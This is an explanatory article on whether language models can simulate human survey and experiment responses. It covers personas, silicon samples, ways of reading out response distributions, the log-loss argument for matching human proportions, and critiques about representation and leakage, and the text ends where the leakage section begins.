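# Can language models simulate how people respond? Personas, response distributions and their limits

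## What it means for a language model to answer as a person

A language model is a program, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Since 2022, researchers have used language models as stand-ins for people. They describe a person to the model, give it a survey question or an experiment, and record the output as if that person had answered. The description, together with the instruction to answer as that person, is called a persona. A set of answers from many personas, analysed like survey data, is called a silicon sample. A digital twin is a persona based on extensive data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would.

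### How the practice began and who uses it

Two groups arrived at the idea within weeks of each other. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed the "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample of participants in a real study, rather than pass for any one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game. Aher and colleagues created simulated participants by varying a surname and a title, and reran four classic studies, including Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter orders volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. The largest model reproduced the findings of three. The exception was the wisdom of crowds study, in which people's varied guesses at an obscure quantity average out near the truth. With newer models, most of the simulated participants gave the correct figure, even for the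 melting point of aluminium.

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the demographic answers of thousands of American survey respondents into short first-person backstories, one for each person, and had GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, continue the text. Vote shares in the silicon sample came within about six percentage points of the survey's in three presidential elections. One of their studies cost only $29 in model fees.

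*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) gave economists their own name for the practice, *Homo silicus*. With *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory, an economist specifies the agent's preferences and budget and deduces what it would do. With *Homo silicus*, the economist puts these in a prompt and runs the scenario on a computer. Horton and colleagues consider this work closer to theory than to data collection, and hold that its results still need to be confirmed in humans. Psychologists took up the question in 2023, when *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues) reviewed the early results and set out caveats about using a model as a participant.

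Companies began selling simulations of people before this question was settled. The computer scientists Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang founded Simile, which closed a $100 million funding round in February 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health and the Australian telecoms company Telstra among its first customers. Its uses included testing interface changes on simulated users and rehearsing earnings calls. Park said the model had correctly forecast eight of ten analyst questions on a simulated call. By July, Simile had raised another $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, as Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. A competitor, Aaru, had reached a headline valuation of about $1 billion in December 2025.

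Political campaigns are another market. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli ranks the products by how closely they track real voters. Voters invented by a chatbot rank lowest, followed by synthetic populations, which reproduce the statistical make-up of an electorate without copying anybody in it. Digital twins rank highest but raise the most legal and computational problems. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Ben Recht, who devoted a class of his graduate forecasting seminar to the subject, counted several startups and hundreds of papers, and remained confused about why anyone thinks this is a good idea.

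### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses their order. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

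The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. A persona is just part of the prompt and, like "come" and "eat" in the example, it makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. The model itself stays the same from one simulated person to the next.

A setting called temperature controls how the software samples an answer from the model's probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. If the model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, a temperature of 0.7 changes that to roughly 77% and 23%. At a temperature of zero, which engineers call greedy decoding, the answer is always "yes". This suits a calculator or a coding assistant, but it removes every minority answer from a simulated population.

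Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a bare survey question with another question or an article about surveys. Argyle and colleagues avoided this by writing the start of a sentence that a name would naturally complete, such as "In 2016, I voted for". Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and nearly every commercial chatbot has gone through it. A researcher can tell such a model "You are a socialist" and ask the question, but post-training tends to concentrate the probability on one or two answers.

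### One question to one persona

In a 1986 study, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people about a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a big snowstorm. Respondents could rate the increase as very unfair, unfair, acceptable or completely fair. About 82% chose one of the two "unfair" options.

Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question after one line giving the respondent's politics, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". They drew 100 answers at a temperature of 1 for each combination of six political positions and four new prices, from $16 to $100, for 2,400 answers in all. The answers varied plausibly with politics and price. Left-leaning personas always called the $20 price unfair or very unfair, right-leaning personas objected less, and larger increases generally drew more disapproval. In about half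 of the combinations, though, all 100 answers were identical.

"Answer as a libertarian" can mean two things, so it is hard to say whether 100 identical answers are a mistake. It might mean giving the answer a typical libertarian would give, in which case repetition is fine. Or it might mean giving the answer of one person drawn from everyone who fits the description, and libertarians presumably do not all agree about shovels. In the second case, the model should reproduce the response distribution, which is the share of a population that would give each possible answer. A one-line persona leaves almost everything about the person open, so most of the variety has to come from the model's probabilities.

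### Reading out a distribution

The most literal way to get a response distribution from a model is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers, as Horton and colleagues did. This repeated sampling takes many draws to become precise. If the model's true share for an answer is 70%, the estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and rare answers need far more draws. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of which of about 300 airports travellers would fly to, estimates that each distribution requires thousands of requests. When the study's model named one destination at a time, the results also collapsed into degenerate distributions at both temperatures tested.

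Reading the next-token probabilities directly avoids counting repeated answers. For a question with k permitted answers, Aher and colleagues divide the probability that the model gives to each answer after the prompt by Z, the sum of those k probabilities. The results equal the shares that infinitely many repetitions would produce, leaving out invalid replies. If Z is well below one, the model would mostly have written something not on the list, so the prompt needs work.

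Reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities is difficult in practice. "Donald", "donald" and "Tru" all count towards the same candidate, so researchers have to add up their probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, and a chatbot may open with "My answer is", in which case its first token has nothing to do with the question. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether the same persona still gave the same answer when the options were reversed or their text was replaced with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, first-token probabilities from the larger models scored 0.27, while forcing the model to write out one valid option scored 0.74.

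Or one can ask for percentages. The prompt describes a group, and the model writes out a line such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". To compare the result with real answers, researchers often use total variation distance. For a human distribution p and a model distribution q over n options, it is

½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|).

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. It ignores the order of the options, so confusing "unfair" with "very unfair" adds as much to the distance as confusing it with "completely fair". For ordered scales, many researchers prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far each answer has to move.

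By this measure, stated percentages do much better than token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave a coin's chance of heads in the prompt and asked for a flip, but the model's probabilities for H and T were still badly wrong. The model came much closer when it produced a string of 30 flips or stated the odds directly. For the opinions of real groups, GPT-4's average distance was 0.550 with token probabilities, 0.278 with a string of 30 answers and 0.229 with percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363.

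That result has shaped later practice. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, uses token probabilities for base models, where they work reasonably well, and stated percentages for post-trained models.

A model may behave quite differently when it answers as a member of a group than when it describes the group in percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared models' stated percentages with their token probabilities for each answer on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions, averaged over three models, and neither was clearly better at picking the most common human answer. The percentages were closer to the spread of human answers. Average entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over the options, was 0.77 for people, between 0.17 and 0.51 for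 token probabilities, and between 0.83 and 0.87 for percentages.

The percentages are, if anything, spread slightly too evenly over the options. An even spread fits a country where opinion is divided, whether or not the model has learned anything about that country. For example, without any persona, one model's percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one of the 66 countries, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion happens to be spread almost evenly over the options.

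The wording of the request can add to the flatness. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) prompts the model for the answer probabilities of a single detailed persona and tells it to avoid probabilities of zero or one unless the persona makes every other answer essentially impossible. Some of the spread in the output therefore comes from that instruction. This may not matter much for estimating opinion, but it matters a good deal in a simulation where personas must act, talk to each other or answer a second question in light of the first, because the model then has to produce one answer at a time. As a workaround, Meister and colleagues suggest using an ordinary random number generator to draw each answer according to the model's stated percentages.

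### Five things a simulation might get right

A claim that a silicon sample "matches" people on the shovel question could mean several things. It could mean that the sample reproduces the topline, which is the result for the whole population (82% call the price rise unfair). It could also refer to the answers by group, such as the shares of libertarians and socialists who object. A political scientist might care more about relations between answers, such as whether people who object to the shovel price also favour rent control. A company selling digital twins has to get one individual's answers right. An experimenter wants the effect of a treatment, such as how many more people object when the new price is $40 instead of $20.

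Success at one of these does not carry over to the others, and the early papers were fairly careful about which they meant. Argyle and colleagues say outright that they do not expect a silicon respondent to match its human counterpart one for one. They were after the groups and the relations. To get a topline they took a weighted average,

P(V) = Σ P(V | b) × P(b),

where P(V | b) is the model's probability of a vote V given backstory b, and P(b) is how common that backstory is in a nationally representative survey. The model supplies only the conditional part. The mix of people comes from the survey, because the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate.

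Later work has often been looser. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) reviewed dozens of studies that compare models with human participants. Some check only whether an effect has the right direction and is statistically significant. Others check its size, the accuracy of individual predictions, the whole distribution, or whether readers can tell the model's text from a person's. Many then treat passing the chosen test as grounds for using the model in a related setting with no human data. Recht sees a deeper split between forecasting and measurement. An election forecast is eventually checked against the vote count, and the forecaster's method doesn't matter. A measurement of public opinion needs something definite to measure, and he doubts that the field has settled what that is.

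### A best guess and a faithful sample

Scoring a simulation by how often it agrees with people can favor a model that misrepresents them. Suppose 70% of a population chooses A and 30% chooses B, and a model always answers A. It agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time, because both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The model therefore scores higher than a real person would, even though it never gives the answer that 30% of the population chooses. Its distribution is 100/0 rather than 70/30, a total variation distance of 0.3. A model that drew its answers at random in the right proportions would have a distance of zero but would agree with people only 58% of the time.

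Saying A every time is a best guess, which suits a forecaster who must bet on one person's answer. A pollster needs a faithful sample, with answers drawn in proportion to how often people give them. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model is by nature more like a random number generator than an estimator. After training on millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1, it would return any number in that range, not 0.5 every time. This correctly describes what training on text is meant to produce, but a finished product can behave differently, as their own 100 identical answers to the shovel question show.

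The choice of read-out method affects how well simulated answers match real ones. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers to four political surveys using eight read-out methods. Making the model pick a single option best matched individual respondents on three of the four surveys, while having it give percentages best matched the distributions of subgroups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of newer models, uses both kinds of prompt for every simulated respondent.

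More detailed personas ease the conflict, at least in principle. If each description determines how the person will answer, the best guesses are also the true answers, and a thousand of them reproduce the correct 70/30 split. But if the descriptions leave every persona with a 70% chance of giving the majority answer, the best guess is the same for all of them, and the split becomes 100/0.

A quick check for this failure is to divide the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. With A coded as 1 and B as 0, the people in the example have a standard deviation of 0.46 and the model that always says A has a standard deviation of zero, so the ratio is zero. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion. The ratio doesn't measure where the answers lie, so a model that split its answers 30/70 instead of 70/30 would still score 1.

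### How a correct topline can hide wrong groups

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose A. The topline, or overall share choosing A, is 50%. The table compares these real answers with those of three imaginary models. Its last column gives Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two variables are related, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Here the variables are group and answer. Argyle and colleagues used Cramér's V to compare relations in their silicon sample with those in the human survey.

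| | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A | Topline | Total variation distance within each group | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% | – | 0.6 |
| Model that ignores the group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model that exaggerates the groups | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model that swaps the groups | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three models match the overall distribution of answers exactly. The model that ignores the group is off by 30 points for each half of the population. The model that exaggerates the difference turns a strong tendency into a rule that everyone in a group follows, yet its distance from the true answers is smaller than that of the model that ignores the group. The model that swaps the groups gives each one the other's answers, but its Cramér's V is still correct because that statistic measures the strength of an association and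 not its direction.

For individuals, the usual measure is the correlation between people's answers to a question and their twins' answers. It is high when the people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use an example to explain how this differs from accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given fuller data might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

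Correlation across questions compares one person's answers with their twin's over a whole questionnaire, and is different from correlation across people. Nearly everyone rates honesty above tax fraud, so a model that gave the same sensible answers for every person could do well across questions without distinguishing one person from another.

Treatment effects are easier to predict than response levels in one respect. They are differences, so an error that is the same in both groups cancels out. Suppose 40% of people object to a price rise when given one explanation and 50% when given another, and a model predicts 60% and 70%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, which is too large an error for a poll, but the model is still right that changing the explanation raises objections by ten points.

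## Why training on human text might produce human answers

General-purpose language models are not specially trained to fill in questionnaires. If their answers resemble people's, the usual explanation is that people wrote the training text, so a program that predicts this text well must in some sense predict people. The full argument has six premises.

1. Training a model to predict text pushes its probabilities towards the proportions found in human text. For a given opening, the model learns how often people continue it in each possible way.
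2. The training text contains the views of the people a researcher wants to simulate.
3. A persona selects text written by such people, and not text that others wrote about them.
4. What these people write matches what they would tell an interviewer.
5. Post-training leaves this ability intact.
6. The model generalises to questions that its training text does not contain.

If all six hold, a persona's response distribution matches that of the people who fit it. Argyle and colleagues, who made the best-known version of this argument, want researchers to check this match separately for each subject and each group before relying on a model.

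### What prediction training rewards

In training, the model receives a stretch of real text, the context c, and assigns a probability q(x | c) to every token x that could come next. The software then computes the log loss, −log q(x | c), for the token x that did come next. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

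Suppose that people continue context c with token x in a share p(x | c) of cases. The expected loss in that context is −Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c). Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits it into two parts:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the human text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human distribution p and the model's distribution q. It is never negative, and is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by reproducing the human proportions exactly.

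In the earlier example, 70% of the population choose A and 30% choose B. With natural logarithms, a model that gives 70/30 has an expected loss of 0.611, which is the entropy of the population's answers. A 50/50 model has a loss of 0.693 and a 99/1 model 1.389. A model that always says A has an infinite loss because it gives B zero probability and some people choose B. That last model would score highest if models were scored by agreement with individual people. Log loss favours matching the population's distribution over always giving the most common answer, and this is the strongest argument for using a text predictor as a stand-in for a population. The result also covers answers longer than one token, since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the losses add up.

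In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) drew random personas from the demographic make-up of an American election survey and had GPT-3.5 vote as each of them. The simulated Biden–Trump split came within about two percentage points of the survey's, with an average divergence of 0.0004.

However, the derivation describes a model at the exact minimum of the loss, which real training does not reach. The average loss also weights each context by how often it occurs. If one token in a hundred million comes from a certain group of writers, and the model's divergence on their text is a large 0.5, the error adds five billionths to the average. A model can therefore be badly wrong about a small group and still have nearly the lowest possible loss.

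### One model, many authors

Human texts often contradict each other, so their average would be no use for simulating a particular kind of person, such as a socialist. The argument therefore holds only if the model can infer from context what sort of person is writing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows how this can happen with a toy encyclopedia. Three types of author each write a third of its articles. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, with no information about who wrote them. The network then generated articles of its own, of which 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36%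 only with an O-type author.

The reason is ordinary probability. Suppose the two lists are equally long and do not overlap, and an article opens with a proposition from list A. An A-type author always writes such a proposition, an O-type author does so half the time and a B-type author never does. The odds are now 2 to 1 that the author is A-type, and after five A propositions in a row they are 32 to 1. A network that predicts the sixth proposition well must represent something equivalent to those odds. Andreas found that a simple classifier identified the author type of 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition, no classifier could do much better, because one O-type author in sixteen will by chance draw the first five from the same list. Setting the internal state to its average for A-type articles made the network produce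 A-type text 89% of the time.

A persona is supposed to work like those opening propositions, but the evidence from real text is patchier. Andreas describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and raising or lowering that unit's value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In another experiment, researchers asked models questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from roughly 38% to 58%, which still left about 42% wrong. A preamble of conspiracy theories pushed the truthful share below 20%, although neither preamble contained any information about the questions.

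Argyle and colleagues make the same idea the core assumption of algorithmic fidelity, their term for how closely the relations between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those within human groups. They assume that the text a model generates comes from a combination of many distributions, and that a well-chosen context can select the one that belongs to a particular group. This would make bias, a common complaint about language models, useful to political scientists. A model may favor a party when answering as one group and oppose it when answering as another, and simulating both groups requires both biases.

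They set four criteria for fidelity: readers can't tell the model's answers from people's, readers can guess the persona from the answer, the answer follows naturally from the persona, and the relations between answers match those in human data. To test the first, they asked 2,873 people to judge whether lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans were written by humans. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were. This result supports the plausibility of single answers, but it doesn't show that the answers occur in the right proportions. A list can look human and still be far more common in the silicon sample than among people.

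*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, is the most general statement of the view. It compares a model trained purely on prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to things that obey those laws. The model is the simulator and the characters are simulacra. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed the movement of the pen. Similarly, a base model has no opinion about the price of snow shovels, and only its personas do. The essay also notes that training on prediction favours realistic text over true text. Simulating a survey requires this, because the simulated public has to make the same mistakes as the real one.

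*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that a model is better described as playing a set of characters, all consistent with the conversation so far, than as playing one character fixed at the start. Each new token narrows the set.

The six premises require only that text drawn from the model has the same statistics as text from such authors, however the model produces it. The word "simulator" can also suggest that the model reruns an author's thinking internally, which the argument doesn't require.

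### The formula behind a persona

The toy encyclopedia generalises to a formula for any persona:

p(answer | question, persona) = Σ p(author | question, persona) × p(answer | question, author).

The sum runs over kinds of author. The first factor is a weight, the probability that this kind of author is behind a text containing that persona and that question. The second is the probability that such an author would continue with the answer. (Splitting it this way assumes that once the author is known, the wording of the persona adds nothing.)

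Premise 1, that the model learns the proportions of human text, makes the left-hand side of the formula a fair description of the model's output. Premise 2, that the people's views are in the text, means that the sum includes these people, with enough writing to estimate their answers. Premise 3 is that the weights fall on people who fit the persona, not on people who write about such people. Premise 4 is that the second factor, which describes what people write, matches what they would tell an interviewer. Post-training can alter both factors, so premise 5 has to cover both. For a question that no one has written about, the model has to extrapolate both factors, and premise 6 is that it does so correctly.

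The question also affects how much weight the model gives to different writers. People who write about rent control are not a random sample of the people who would answer a survey question about it, and a persona that mentions only age and sex does little to correct for that.

### Whose views the text contains

Behavioural science has relied heavily on people who are easy for universities to recruit. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that investing in "AI surrogates" risks entrenching the practices that made the field narrow, rather than widening it as some hope, while researchers come to believe that their findings apply more widely than they do. Part of the reason, according to Crockett (2026) in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, is that models reflect the viewpoints of their engineers and of the people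 who appear in the training data, and their apparent objectivity hides those viewpoints. Outsiders cannot check the training data of commercial models. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed what it trained its models on, so premise 2 concerns text that the researcher has never seen.

*Which Humans?* (2023) compared language models with large cross-cultural datasets and found that the models' performance on psychological tasks most resembles that of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance falls steeply as cultural distance from those societies increases, with a correlation of −0.70.

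A correlation like this has two possible explanations. The model may have seen too little text from the other societies, in which case premise 2 fails and no prompt can fix the problem. Or it may have seen enough, but nothing in the prompt gives that text enough weight. Sun and colleagues' data suggest that the volume of text is not the only factor, even within one country. Over ten questions on social and political topics, their simulated answers diverged from the survey's by an average of 0.63 for Black respondents and 0.25 for white ones. But the average was also higher for Democrats (0.55) than for Republicans (0.26), although Democrats are well represented online.

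Kozlowski and Evans (2025) take a more hopeful view of the same material in *Simulating Subjects*, arguing that exposure to so much online text teaches models the perspectives and linguistic styles of diverse social and cultural groups. According to Hullman and colleagues, they propose that researchers first establish that simulated and human subjects are interchangeable in one setting, then use the simulation where human data are hard or impossible to get, such as for hard-to-reach populations or past attitudes.

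*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique correct but incomplete. It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them, alongside human validation, to make research on diverse participants cheaper. It also attributes much of the narrow range of people studied to obstacles that existed before language models: cross-cultural studies are costly, marginalised communities resist conventional recruitment, and historical populations cannot be reached.

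A model that matches one population's answers may not match another's. When a community is expensive to survey, a small human sample can settle whether the model matches it. Simulation is most needed for people who can't be surveyed at all, such as the dead, but the case for it is weakest for them because the model can't be checked this way. A match with living Americans shows that the model has enough text by living Americans, but not how much it has by, say, nineteenth-century farmhands.

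### Text by a group and text about it

Even when the training data includes a group's own writing, the persona has to prompt the model to draw on it. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a kind of author is proportional to how much text such authors produce, multiplied by how likely they are to write the persona's words. People seldom introduce themselves the way a persona does. One of Argyle and colleagues' backstories reads, "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." Novelists, satirists and training-manual writers are more likely than Republicans to write such sentences.

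Suppose, to use invented numbers, that strong Republicans write 100 times as much political text as people who parody them, but a parodist is 300 times as likely to open with a list of demographic labels. The odds are then 3 to 1 that a text with that opening is a parody. If 70% of real strong Republicans take the hard-line position on some question, and every parody does, the persona will take it 92.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1). The persona is a caricature even though the model has reproduced the text perfectly. The caricature would still pass Argyle and colleagues' second criterion, because exaggeration makes the persona easier to guess.

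Lin (2024), *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, raises a related worry. It groups the errors of replacing participants with models into six fallacies. One is "essentializing identities", roughly the assumption that a label such as "Black woman" determines what a person thinks. A researcher who writes a one-line persona may be making that assumption, and so may the people who wrote the training text that the persona leads the model to imitate.

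One response is to avoid labels. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025), which defends the practice, recommends putting demographic information into the prompt implicitly. A surname, as used in Aher and colleagues' experiments, is a cue that members of a group leave in their writing without meaning to, and it is less likely than a label to make the model imitate someone parodying the group. To counter models' tendency to please the user, the paper also suggests having the model predict as an expert would instead of playing the persona. This abandons premise 3, because the model now draws on what pollsters and sociologists have written about the group, and its answers are as good as that writing. Asking a model for a group's percentages does much the same thing, which may be part of why it often works better than asking for an answer in character.

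Lin also notes that models react strongly to small changes of wording that human readers would ignore. The formula predicts some of this, because spelling, punctuation and formality are all evidence about an author, so changing them changes the weights. But it doesn't explain why a model's answer would change with the order of the options, which reveals nothing about who is answering.

### What people write and what they would say

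In Andreas's account of where training text comes from, a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes. The corpus contains only the writing. In an interview the order is different, because someone else first decides that the person will express a view on a particular topic, such as snow shovels.

Product reviews, for example, can overrepresent angry buyers. Suppose 80% of buyers are satisfied and 20% are angry, and that one satisfied buyer in twenty writes a review, compared with one angry buyer in five. Reviewers from each group then make up 4% of all buyers, so half the reviews are angry. A model that learned these reviews perfectly would produce a 50/50 split, while a survey of buyers would find 80/20. Taking the mix of backstories from a representative survey, as Argyle and colleagues do, gives the sample the right proportion of young women,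 but it doesn't correct for which young women wrote the text the model learned from.

What people write also depends on who may be reading. Lin's example is the unfinished sentence "Mao Zedong was". A model trained only on text in simplified characters, the script of mainland China, would probably complete it more favourably than one trained only on English or on traditional characters. Lin argues that the completion depends on the corpus and should not be taken for anybody's opinion.

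That is a fair warning about private belief, but premise 4 concerns only what people would tell an interviewer, and people give interviewers guarded answers too. The right comparison is between the pressures on a writer and those on a respondent, either of whom may be more guarded. People may be franker on an anonymous forum than in a survey, and more careful when they post under their own names.

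Kozlowski and Evans list nine characteristics of current models that are likely to impair the simulation of people, including social acceptability bias, uniformity, atemporality and "poverty of sensory experience". They think there are promising remedies for each, and that the method needs continual re-testing as models change. The lack of sensory experience matters most where an answer depends on the senses. Lin points out that people blind from birth can work out a good deal about how animals look, but their picture does not fully match that of sighted people, especially for colour. Similarly, a model asked whether a new yoghurt is too sour can draw only on what people have written about sour yoghurt. The limitation is presumably smaller for questions about immigration policy, since most respondents also get their opinions partly from words.

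Lin's more fundamental objection is that a language model has no opinions, communicative intentions or experience of the world, so treating it as a participant is a category mistake. The argument from training text does not depend on whether we can speak of a persona's intentions. The published version of the critique, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence (matching outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (matching underlying processes). The six premises are claims about functional equivalence only. Lin accepts models as tools for role play and rapid hypothesis testing, provided that researchers validate the output against human data, which is close to what Argyle and colleagues proposed.

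Mechanism does matter for premise 6, though. If a model and a person reach the same answer by the same process, there is some reason to expect them to agree on the next question. Agreement is weaker evidence of this when their processes differ, even if they have agreed on a hundred questions. Anthis and colleagues call this problem "alienness" and list it among five challenges that simulation still has to meet.

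### Two premises that only tests can settle

The log-loss derivation applies to a base model. Post-training, as Shanahan describes it, also uses human raters' feedback on things like toxicity and bias. Nothing in that stage trains the model to match how often people give each answer. Developers also want a model that is more accurate and more helpful than the average person, which is why Lin counts treating models as the average human among the six fallacies. The ability to reproduce a population might still survive post-training and emerge with the right prompt. Comparing a base model and its post-trained version against the same human answers would test this.

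Premise 6, on unseen questions, has a reasonable argument on each side. *Simulators* says that language is built from reusable parts. A model that has learned these parts can combine them to describe things and situations that never occurred in training, as most prompts that produce coherent text require. But the essay also acknowledges that many different "laws of physics" may predict the training text equally well and make different predictions outside it. Training cannot distinguish between them because they have the same loss. Tests of this premise need questions whose results were unavailable when the model was trained. Otherwise, a model that repeats published polls will look like one that generalises.

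### Three hard cases

Elderly shepherds who have never used the internet have written almost nothing, so their weight in the formula is close to zero whatever the persona says. Nearly all the weight goes to other writers, such as journalists, aid workers and the shepherds' grandchildren. Andreas, whose examples are all in English, warns that a model's inferences about authors are probably weaker, or missing entirely, in languages with less text. Weighting the personas to match a census makes this worse in one way, because it gives full weight to the answers based on the least text. The simulated answers may still be right if the shepherds' views resemble those of neighbours who do write, or if a visiting anthropologist described them well, but a researcher would have to ask some shepherds to find out.

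The argument could also apply to questions nobody has written about, such as whether delivery drones should be allowed to fly over cemeteries. Andreas imagines a model that has to continue the phrase "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, but a good continuation depends on what else a person who did believe it would be likely to think. People asked about the drones likewise have no stored answer and must put one together from their feelings about noise, technology and the dead. If the training text contains those feelings in the right combinations, a model could arrive at a similar distribution of answers.

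A model would do worse on a question that was new because the world had changed. If its training text ends the week before a scandal breaks, it has not learned about the scandal. It has also learned from many years of writing at once. Kozlowski and Evans presumably mean something like this by atemporality. Adding news reports to the prompt supplies the event but not the public's reaction to it.

"Don't know" answers are especially hard to learn from text. Suppose 36% of the public favour a proposal, 24% oppose it and 40% have no opinion. People without an opinion rarely write about the proposal, so text about it divides 60/40 between supporters and opponents. A model that reproduces this split exactly has a total variation distance of 0.4 from the public's real answers, all because it leaves out the "don't know" answers.

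A study's design can hide the problem. Sun and colleagues limited GPT-3.5's output to one or two tokens so that it would name a candidate or one of the listed options. Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one likewise discards whatever else the model would have said. Offering "don't know" as an option helps only if the model has some basis for estimating how often people choose it. People's own writing provides very little, but published survey tables report the figure. For this answer, the model may therefore do better when asked to predict survey results than when asked to respond as a member of the public.

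## Matching national opinion, and how much of the match is recall

The best-known evidence that a language model can match a nation's opinions is still Argyle and colleagues' study of GPT-3. The researchers gave the model backstories based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, so they could check each simulated vote against a real one. The two agreed about 90% of the time, a figure cited in the survey company Verasight's own test of the method, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). The literature overview *AI-generated survey data* reports that correlations for vote choice were 0.90 to 0.94 from 2012 to 2020, but that the method failed for independents, who identify with neither party. These results bear on the last of the four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, that relations between answers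 match those in human data.

The failure for independents suggests that the accuracy came from the party and ideology given in the backstories. A simple rule that Republicans vote Republican and Democrats vote Democratic would also predict most American votes correctly without any AI, and it makes no prediction for independents.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, was an early test of the method's limits. They gave ChatGPT personas based on respondents to the same survey and had it rate social and political groups on "feeling thermometers", scales that run from cold to warm. According to Verasight's summary, the simulated ratings varied far less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. Researchers use regression coefficients to express how much an answer changes with something like age or party.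 *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the coefficients estimated from the silicon sample were wrong, some of them with the sign reversed.

### How leakage inflates a test

All these studies were backtests, which score a model on results that already exist. If the questions or results are in the model's training data, a problem known as leakage, the model can score well by repeating them.

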